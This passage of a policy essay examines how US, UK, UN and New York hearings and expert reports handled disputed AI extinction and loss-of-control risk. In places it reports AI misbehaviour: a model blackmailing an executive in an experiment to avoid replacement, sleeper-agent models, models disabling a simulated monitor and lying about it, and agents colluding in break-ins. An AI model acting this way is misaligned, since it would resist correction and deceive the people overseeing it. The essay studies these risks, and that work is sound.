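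The hearing also blurred a disagreement about what the law should cover. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", and PBS's *Watch live* reports that she disagreed in her prepared remarks with proposals by Altman and Marcus. The difference matters for loss of control because a dangerous model that a company had built but not yet released would need a licence under Altman's plan, while Montgomery's rules would apply only once somebody used it.

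Senator Dick Durbin was more struck by what the companies had in common. He could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote in a summary published the same day that the witnesses had advocated licensing and transparency, which fits Altman much better than Montgomery. The summary's opening list of the committee's concerns includes jobs, privacy, disinformation and intellectual property, but not extinction.

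### July 2023: three worried witnesses and one wrong date

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell, and this time Blumenthal spoke openly of human extinction. In his opening remarks, he said the danger was "not science fiction or fantasy" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

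With no sceptic on the panel, the main danger was that senators would think the witnesses agreed more than they did. Blumenthal told the witnesses they all seemed to think superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio gently corrected the senator, saying superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades.

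The mistake of applying the most precise date to the most frightening danger was easy to make, because the witnesses had described several dangers in a short time. A senator who left before Bengio's answer would have wrongly believed that one of the three had given that deadline.

The witnesses also differed on what would make AI safe enough. Amodei asked for demanding tests before release and for money to improve them, because without good measurement any regulation would become "a rubber stamp". Russell preferred methods that give mathematical guarantees. He compared AI with nuclear power, where engineers once had to show that a design would have a major accident no more than once in 10,000 years and now have to show no more than once in 10 million. A model can pass every test its examiners think of even if nobody can prove that its accident rate is that low, so a law based on Russell's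 standard could keep Amodei's products off the market.

Bengio, sitting beside the head of a company that sells AI, added that organisations set up to defend humanity against a rogue AI should not be run for profit. The witnesses shared a fear but had real differences, which a committee drafting a law would have needed to explore. The questions soon moved to where companies get their chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan.

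One of Russell's proposals was a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. This looks more practical now than it may have at the time, because within three years companies were admitting to such break-ins.

### September 2024: the insiders

Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September 2024. Hendrix lists four witnesses, none of whom spoke for an AI company: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a Californian group concerned with technology and democracy.

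*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) focused on subjects where she saw a gap between discussion inside leading AI companies and discussion outside them. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gave senators the example of OpenAI, which was working towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defined this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and companies like it were raising billions of dollars to pursue it.

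This kind of evidence suits a hearing. Senators cannot judge whether a company will succeed in building such a system, but an insider can tell them that the company is trying and how seriously its staff take the possibility. Lawmakers may want to prepare for a company's plans even if they doubt those plans will work.

The legislators heard less about OpenAI's side. Saunders told them that "OpenAI will say they are improving," according to the technology news site TechTarget, and added that he and others who had resigned doubted the company would be ready in time. He may well have been right, but a critic's prediction of OpenAI's defence is a poor substitute for hearing it from the company.

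Two members of the panel held views that could have led to another argument. Mitchell had helped write both the "stochastic parrots" paper and the 2023 letter that called talk of an AI apocalypse a dangerous distraction, while Saunders had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about general intelligence. Four days before the hearing, *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda for AI Doomers* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024) had covered this divide and a recent article in which Toner and Arnold urged supporters of regulation to find common ground.

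Saunders's requests would fit such an agenda. He asked for whistleblower protections, for tests before and after a company releases a system, and for companies to share the results. People worried about racist software and people worried about extinction could support all three. An observer at the hearing wrote in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* that the witnesses used many analogies and stressed that it was not too late to act. A shared message like this helps a bill find supporters, but a regulator with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on testing for each danger.

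### June 2025: two races and a stopwatch

The House committee on competition with China held a hearing on 25 June 2025 subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Fourteen members questioned three witnesses, and the session lasted an hour and 40 minutes, including opening statements.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who represents the AI Policy Network, said the word "race" meant both America's competition with China for commercial and military advantage and humanity's race "against time" to prepare for superintelligence, which people might lose control of. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought very powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He said winning was necessary but developers also had to get safety right. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, worried America would fall behind if it took "counsel of our fears".

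Representative Ritchie Torres treated Beall's two races as one. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably emerge as the superpower of the century, which assumes that the country could control it. Torres then asked Clark, rather than Beall, whether the Manhattan Project was a good comparison. Clark replied that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, had been developed by private companies, and that America needed energy and computing power at home. Beall had questioned the assumption of control in his opening statement, but he had no chance to answer Torres.

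Clark and Mahnken contradicted each other most clearly when Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether attention to safety would slow America down. Clark said that companies had seen no trade-off so far, and argued that reliability would help sell AI as airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. Johnson then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, and Mahnken said, "Absolutely." Johnson thanked them and ended his questioning.

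The two answers may conflict less than they seem to. Clark was describing the present market, and Mahnken was worried about excessive caution in future. A follow-up question could have established whether Clark expected a trade-off once models became more dangerous. Later in the hearing, when Representative Ro Khanna asked about compulsory outside checks, Clark spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". Nobody asked him how this fitted with his answer to Johnson.

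People who followed the hearing in the press could miss the disagreement. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Johnson's question and Mahnken's answer but left out Clark's reply.

Mahnken also said he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks. No one challenged this claim, though it supported much of his case for speed and someone could have checked it. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, sat on Sanders's panel ten months later, so at least some people in China were discussing the risks.

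In an experiment set at a fictional company, Anthropic's model sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about this. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. But publishing a fault only makes people aware of it and does not fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown such "sleeper agents" were possible, and that one of its teams would need about a month to test a model for them. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

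Time ran out during the most direct questions about loss of control. Representative Seth Moulton asked what an international agreement on AI should contain. When Mahnken started to explain why the world was far from one, Moulton cut in: "We were limited on time, so if you don't have an answer". Beall then listed three subjects for an agreement and had just reached the last, superintelligence, when Moulton's time expired.

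Representative Jill Tokuda spent most of her turn on agency budgets and infrastructure. She then asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and create an independent power that the whole world would have to deal with. She had no time left for a reply, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing. Written answers can be more careful than spoken ones, but other witnesses and members can't respond to them during the hearing.

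Representative Nathaniel Moran asked Beall what red line America could not let China cross. Beall answered that danger would start when a system with human-level abilities could build its own successors. That line applies to American companies as much as Chinese ones. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed, and finished by repeating that America had to win the race.

### April 2026: one blunt question at a roundtable

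In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee tried a roundtable with company executives, academics and other experts. AP reported that members raised chatbots in government offices, fake pornography, AI in the war with Iran, and energy use. Representative Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank ITIF, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he also wanted the federal government to fund safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Beall, who had described a race against time the year before, warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security.

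Crane invited anyone who was worried to say so, which is an advantage over questioning a single witness, but his wording also made it easy to reply with a feeling. AP gives no reason for Atkinson's confidence, and it would have been useful to ask him next what he would expect to see if he were wrong. His support for research suggests that he was less certain than his first sentence sounded.

### 30 September 2026: Hawley leaves extinction aside

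By the time Hawley chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI", several heads of AI companies had warned that their technology might threaten humanity. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to appear. The hearing's main example was the Hugging Face break-in that July.

Hawley said he did not know whether AI posed an existential threat, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. He wanted to discuss who would pay for the damage AI causes, and was tired of "talk about the end of the world" from companies that refused to take the blame. He said a company that breaks something should pay for it, whether its agents crash an emergency room or shut down a bank. He had raised the liability of AI companies as early as the May 2023 hearing, according to his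 office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023).

He has a point that companies should not describe their products as uncontrollable while avoiding responsibility for them. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction. Liability could still reduce the larger danger indirectly if fear of lawsuits over small accidents led companies to fix faults that might otherwise cause big ones.

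Liability does not always avoid the scientific dispute either. Hawley proposed to hold companies responsible for agents they design recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a court might have to decide which experts a company should have listened to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, so the court would have much less reason to ask who was right about the danger.

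Kokotajlo, another witness, feared instead that once companies fully automated AI research, people would no longer notice when their systems misbehaved. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. His proposal was meant to slow this work before an accident, while Hawley's would mainly apply after one.

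The senators' discussion of a slowdown turned to China. Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego questioned that premise, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. His question does not show that China would slow down, since a government can control its agents tightly and still race to make them more capable. But it turned a general assertion into a claim about Chinese policy that people could investigate.

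Gallego also showed how well the format can work for a factual question. He asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He explained that researchers had already seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before, and that they had no reliable way to monitor it. The exchange was brief and gave senators a claim that other experts could confirm or deny.

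### October 2026: New York asks for a number

The New York City Council went further than Congress to get people to attend. According to Gioino, the council, which rarely issues subpoenas, subpoenaed Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, and called all 51 members together for the first time since 2022. Kevin Dugan of the Wall Street Journal reported that the council had scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers for 5 October.

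Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each AI company how it would "quantify the risk" in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

By Dwyer's standard, a 1% risk is unacceptable, so if OpenAI does not know whether the risk is below 1%, it does not know whether its work is acceptable. She could reply that the company plans to reduce the risk before it builds anything more dangerous. The council would then need to know what level of risk OpenAI is aiming for and how OpenAI would recognise that it had reached that level.

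Menin came close to this when she raised a remark by Altman, published the day before, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. She asked why the public should agree to that. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important for as many people as possible to benefit. She did not say which risks the public should accept.

The former employees did offer estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI "on the current path", and that this could end in extinction. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. The two men may disagree less than these figures suggest, because Coxon's was for loss of control and he gave none for extinction. A council member who recorded "over 50%" and "33%" as estimates of the same outcome would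 have been mistaken, and the term P(doom) makes that mistake easy to make.

Menin put one group of witnesses' argument to another by asking executives about scenarios like Coxon's. The Commons business committee did this more systematically in the inquiry it opened eight days later. A chair who does this can make up for some of the missing cross-examination, as long as the critics testify first and the members understand the criticism well enough to press it.

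### Ways round the argument

In these hearings, members who could not settle the dispute tended to ask for a numerical estimate, turn to a more immediate harm, talk about China, or look for a measure that all sides could support. Any of these responses can help a committee but can also obscure its original question.

Bengio volunteered the most useful number in July 2023, when he said that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He did not explain how he reached the figure, so it deserves little trust, but lawmakers need estimates of this kind. A hundredfold reduction would make r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove in the earlier formula, equal to 0.99, compared with 0.1 in the worked example. With that value, even the sceptic's 0.1% would justify the cheap measure, because 0.001 × 0.99 × 100 is about 0.1, twice the measure's cost. Experts who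 will never agree on the size of the risk might still productively debate how much of it a particular law would remove.

When members turn from extinction to a nearer harm, it matters whether they say so. Blumenthal's remark about jobs in May 2023 made it seem that Altman's warning might have been about employment. Hawley, by contrast, said that he did not know about extinction and wanted to discuss something else. This left the question of extinction open and gave the committee a problem for which it had evidence.

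Talk of a race with China often assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Suppose America has a 60% chance of building it first, and whoever builds it has a 50% chance of keeping control. The chance of a superintelligence under American control is then 30%. If hurrying lowers the chance of control to 40%, America needs a 75% chance of being first to get back to 30%. (This treats a Chinese system under control as no better than one that nobody controls, which favours racing.) Someone who shares Coxon's view therefore has much more reason to worry about hurrying than someone who thinks control is almost certain.

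Legislators can take both China and loss of control seriously. Amodei argued in 2023 that restricting the supply of chips would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Beall made a similar case in 2025, saying that the two countries' relative speed was what mattered. On this view, America can be more careful if it also slows China down. The argument fails if China can make its own chips soon or if American companies use the extra time to go faster, and a committee could ask witnesses about both possibilities.

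Testing is the most widely supported measure. Atkinson, who did not expect AI to kill legislators' constituents, wanted to know more about how models work, and Beall wanted a classified programme to test for loss of control. Clark also wanted the government to be able to test models. But when Khanna asked him whether some checks should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early and that experts should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his forecast, very powerful AI could arrive about six months after that, which would leave Congress only those six months to decide whether voluntary testing was enough and, if it wasn't, to pass a law.

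Even support for testing depends on the disputed belief that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly understand when people are evaluating them, so their test behaviour will soon reveal almost nothing about what they would do in a new situation. If he is right, a dangerous model could pass, and a committee that had agreed on testing because nobody objected would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

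## How uncertainty and dissent are written down for policymakers

After a hearing or an expert review, someone has to write down what the experts disagreed about. Lawmakers who never met the experts will rely on that record, and small choices of wording can make a danger seem remote, serious or settled.

### The climate panel's two scales

The best-known system for writing about scientific uncertainty comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Its authors use calibrated language, meaning fixed verbal terms for likelihood or confidence, each tied to a stated range or standard. These are the main terms for likelihood:

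| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale covers confidence, from "very low" to "very high". *ClimateX* (2023) explains that authors choose one of its five levels based on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. Confidence is different from likelihood, so someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when they have enough evidence to support one.

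*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* holds up the IPCC as a model for AI, partly because calibrated terms let scientists report a disagreement honestly when they cannot reach a consensus. That approach could work well for something researchers can measure, such as how often AI models give false answers, but it would work badly for the risk of extinction.

The evidence on extinction is thin and experts disagree, so authors would have to assign low confidence to almost any statement about it. The guidance would then discourage them from stating a likelihood. A hurried reader might take "low confidence that AI will cause extinction" to mean that extinction is improbable, even though "low confidence that AI will not cause extinction" would be just as accurate.

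The likelihood terms are also too coarse for small risks of enormous harm. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration ended at 20%, which is "unlikely". The sceptics' 0.12% is "exceptionally unlikely", but so is one in a million. The 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023 counts as "very unlikely", a phrase that in ordinary speech means there is no need to worry. By Price's aviation standard, 5% is half a million times too high. (Experts and the public often understand such words differently anyway, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes.)

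The paper on NeurIPS also repeats an older criticism that IPCC authors who aim for consensus may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. This matters more for AI because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

### The Lords estimate the chance of extinction

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper house, used likelihood terms to describe existential risk. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and gathered more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its 13 members looked mainly at what language models might do over the next three years.

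The committee specified what it meant by a catastrophic risk from AI, the period it was assessing, and what information was missing. It used a threshold from the government's National Risk Register, which includes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It concluded that AI was "not likely" to cause such a disaster within three years, but that it could not rule one out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to publish such signs urgently.

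The wording on existential risk is less clear. The committee thought it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. It also called the chance of one materialising "non-zero" and "remote".

The committee gave no percentages for these terms in its discussion of existential risk, but British intelligence analysts define "almost certain" as at least 95%, "highly likely" as 80–90%, and a "remote chance" as at most 5%. If the committee meant the terms in this sense, it contradicted itself. An 80–90% chance of getting through the decade safely leaves a 10–20% chance of disaster, and the chance that the disaster ever happens must be at least that high. Hinton also gives 10–20%, but over 30 years.

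The members probably meant to be very reassuring about the near future and slightly less so about the next ten years. They surely did not mean to sound more worried than Hinton. The contradiction appears only when someone replaces the words with numbers.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a session with four witnesses, who cited little evidence about the probability of extinction. The chair opened by asking for "a simple answer" about existential risk, and two of the witnesses responded. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, said he did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell mostly agreed about the models of the time but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which they would need to do to overcome human resistance. He added that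 some of his colleagues thought people might have "as little as five years" to work out what to do. Russell was more cautious, but could not say with any certainty that people had more than 20.

The committee's report quotes Russell on the puzzle and the 20 years but leaves out the five. It also cites Oxford researchers who said that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require, and a Microsoft policy director who expected AI safety to mature. Some surveys it mentions gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. That figure could support the ten-year judgement, because if extinction requires human-level AI, the risk by 2035 can be no more than 10%. The committee did not make this argument, which would have been open to challenge because researchers in the survey AI Impacts published that January gave a 10% chance of machines beating people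 at every task by 2027.

The executive summary goes further and calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The underlying chapter describes the threat as "highly disputed", finds no consensus on its long-term likelihood and says the government has a duty to keep monitoring it. A minister who read only the summary would learn the committee's opinion but not that the experts were divided.

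The three-year forecast runs until early 2027 and looks likely to hold, but this is weak evidence of who was right, since hardly anyone on the worried side expected extinction so soon. The committee's description of AI's abilities became outdated sooner. The committee said research suggested that AI agents could not yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, though it could not rule out a leap. The break-ins of 2026 showed that the members were right to add that caveat.

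They had also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. Two years and nine months later, Burnham read MPs a warning about loss of control from the institute that the committee had asked for warning signs. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the Lords had debated the report in November 2024, on a motion that only asked the House to take note of it.

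### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* gives no likelihood for loss of control, in words or numbers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, after shorter updates such as the one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so nobody else has a veto. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's method protects the scientists from political bargaining, but it means that no government has committed to the findings. A US Commerce Department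 official sat on the panel for the first edition. The second edition's panel list has no American nominee, although most of the leading AI developers are American.

Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* hold very different views. Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan are senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group. Narayanan and Kapoor are the two Princeton researchers who distrust probabilities of existential risk. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any particular contributor's views, so a reader cannot tell which of them would object to which sentence. In the first edition (Bengio, 2025), the contributors admitted that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", which is honest but gives a legislator nothing to follow up.

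The wording on loss of control has become more informative over time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, first published in May 2024, attributed the concern to "a subset of researchers" and warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss of control "implausible", while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity. They trace the disagreement to three conditions, all necessary for loss of control: AI systems with the required abilities, a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

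They then give evidence on each. On ability, models in laboratory tests have disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it, but agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers and copy themselves. On tendency, they describe an AI agent that researchers had trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal. On opportunity, a model that can create new accounts on a cloud-computing service could do things that a customer-service chatbot could not.

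A committee could ask witnesses which of the three items on this list they doubt. LeCun, for example, would probably say the second.

The description of the split is vaguer. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept both views, that it is "implausible" and that it is "likely enough to deserve attention". The section does not indicate how many experts hold each view, although surveys had asked thousands of them about closely related risks. The chapter on future capabilities has a similar problem. It contains four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and describes it as "plausible" that progress could slow, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically. A finance minister would plan differently if the chance of a dramatic acceleration were one in three than if it were one in fifty.

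A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. Writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced a model that did well on a reasoning test which many experts had thought was beyond AI for the time being. Bengio, the report's chair, added a note saying he had been one of those experts and telling readers to bear the new results in mind. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025 and described the evidence that AI agents might collude as "limited". Five months after it appeared, about 700 agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face.

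Each section of the report by Bengio and colleagues ends with "challenges for policymakers" instead of recommendations. For loss of control, they ask whether there should be rules on what AI systems may access in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They add that strict limits could reduce the benefits of AI, while loose ones could increase the danger. They describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

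This restraint probably makes it easier for nominees from China, India and Britain to advise on the same document. It also leaves legislators to judge which measures are worth adopting, whereas California's expert working group offered its lawmakers policy principles.

The choice of topics can also favour one side. The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. A narrower report can go deeper, but researchers who think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would find their main concerns missing. Bengio and colleagues refer readers to a new United Nations panel for the dropped subjects.

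### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to United Nations in India's *AI explained*. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists security, jobs, the environment, human rights and child safety among the subjects covered. This breadth lets the same document include the concerns of researchers who worry about discrimination or corporate power and of those who worry about losing control of AI.

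A press release from the United Nations (2026) highlighted the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait." His advice goes beyond the science, since the evidence dilemma is about whether governments should wait. An official presenting a panel's report can recommend action even when the panel makes no recommendations.

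The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) lists the co-chairs as Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Bengio therefore leads or co-leads both main international reviews. If the two reviews reach the same judgement, lawmakers should not count it as two independent findings, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another.

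### The case against probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the idea that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, especially if the restriction harms some more than others. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download would hurt the companies and researchers who build on them. The government can use a forecaster's estimate to justify such a ban only if the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

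The essay considers three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The most common is to look at similar past events. People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or control it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's technology and not the systems people fear.

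A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes gives exact odds of catching a thief because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI's future nearly that well. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

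That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a common method of scoring forecasts, the logarithmic rule, rewards people for guessing high. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so someone who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% lowers a forecaster's average score about twice as much as saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters may ignore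 this incentive when nobody will score their answers for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Policymakers who do take the figures literally may multiply even a 1% risk by billions of lives and conclude that they must stop AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore urge policymakers to reject restrictions based on such estimates and to ignore surveys that only report researchers' average guess. They accept forecasts of nearer and clearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs.

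### Two replies

One reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A legislature that rejects the expensive measure in the earlier worked example is acting as if the risk were below 5%. A PhD researcher whom Marcus quotes in his newsletter says that people care about P(doom) only as it relates to specific decisions, and would start by finding the level at which a decision changes. This is easier because a committee can ask whether the risk is above or below 5% without agreeing on an exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the 5% itself depends on guesses about how well the measure works and how bad the loss would be. It does, but the decision depends on those guesses even if the number is left out.

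They also make such judgements themselves. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is about the probability of something that has never happened. They also say that 15% is about a thousand times more than they could comfortably call techno-optimism, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

Others reply that vague words hide disagreement. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that numbers can usefully inform policy even for unique events. One benefit raised in the discussion of this post is accountability, because people can check whose forecasts of AI progress come true, although this cannot help with forecasts of extinction itself.

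Khan's remark supports using numbers better than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case against them. If she had only called herself an optimist, the experts would have assumed she agreed with other optimists. They discovered the misunderstanding because she gave a figure. By contrast, the Lords committee's wording hid a contradiction that percentages would have exposed.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against a single figure given without an explanation. Their case is much weaker against a report that prints several estimates, each with its reasons, and presents them as evidence of what experts believe rather than as a measurement of the danger. They ask for something close to this themselves, since they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

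### Three ways to report a split

A parliamentary clerk may have to summarise the dispute about extinction from AI for members who will read only a few lines. The clerk could write a sentence that everyone accepts, give a range of estimates, or set out named positions and the main point on which they disagree.

| Form | What the clerk might write |
|---|---|
| Consensus sentence | Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but agree that dangerous capabilities need better tests. |
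| Range | In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. |
| Named positions with a crux | Yampolskiy thinks a single failure to control a superintelligence could be final. LeCun thinks other AI systems would contain it. They differ on whether people could recover from such a failure. |

The consensus sentence is short, keeps its meaning when quoted, and suits points that are settled. But people who want opposite laws could cite the same sentence. Its author may also overstate the agreement, as Schumer seems to have done at the close of his forum on doomsday scenarios.

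A range shows how far apart the experts are, and members can compare it with the level at which a policy becomes worthwhile. The two levels in the earlier example, 0.5% and 5%, both fall between 0.25% and 12%, so members would learn that this range settles neither decision. It covers only the middle half of the experts, leaving out the most and least worried quarters. The full range of published opinion, from LeCun's effective zero to Yampolskiy's 99%, would give members almost no information. A range also leaves out the experts' reasons, and readers may not realise that many of the experts are unsure of their own figures.

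Attributing positions to named experts takes more space, but it gives members questions for the next witness and something to look for in the news. However, naming two experts may suggest two equal camps, or lead members to side with the more famous person. The clerk can reduce both problems by adding the range of opinion and, where surveys show it, roughly how many experts hold each view. This would also include the many researchers who think the risk deserves concern but is overstated.

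The report from Bengio's team already identifies the three conditions that the dispute over loss of control depends on. The next edition could add what evidence would change each side's mind, and later editions could say whether that evidence had appeared. One candidate is the crux from the adversarial collaboration, which was whether AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow their disagreement very little, so even a report that tracked the right evidence would probably have to describe a divided field for years.

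## How audiences respond to debates and to stated uncertainty

Clerks who summarise the dispute seldom learn what readers thought of it. Organisers of staged debates are more likely to find out what their audience thought, because they can poll it before and after.

### The Munk Debate

Perhaps the best-known debate on extinction from AI took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Tickets sold out, according to Munk Debates. The speakers had about 40 minutes of open discussion.

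Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Afterwards, 64% voted for it and 36% against. Munk Debates gives the win to whichever side gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won even though most voters still supported it.

The second vote was unreliable. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system apparently broke down at the end and the organisers asked for votes by email. He did not know how many people replied. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents had replied, measured support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

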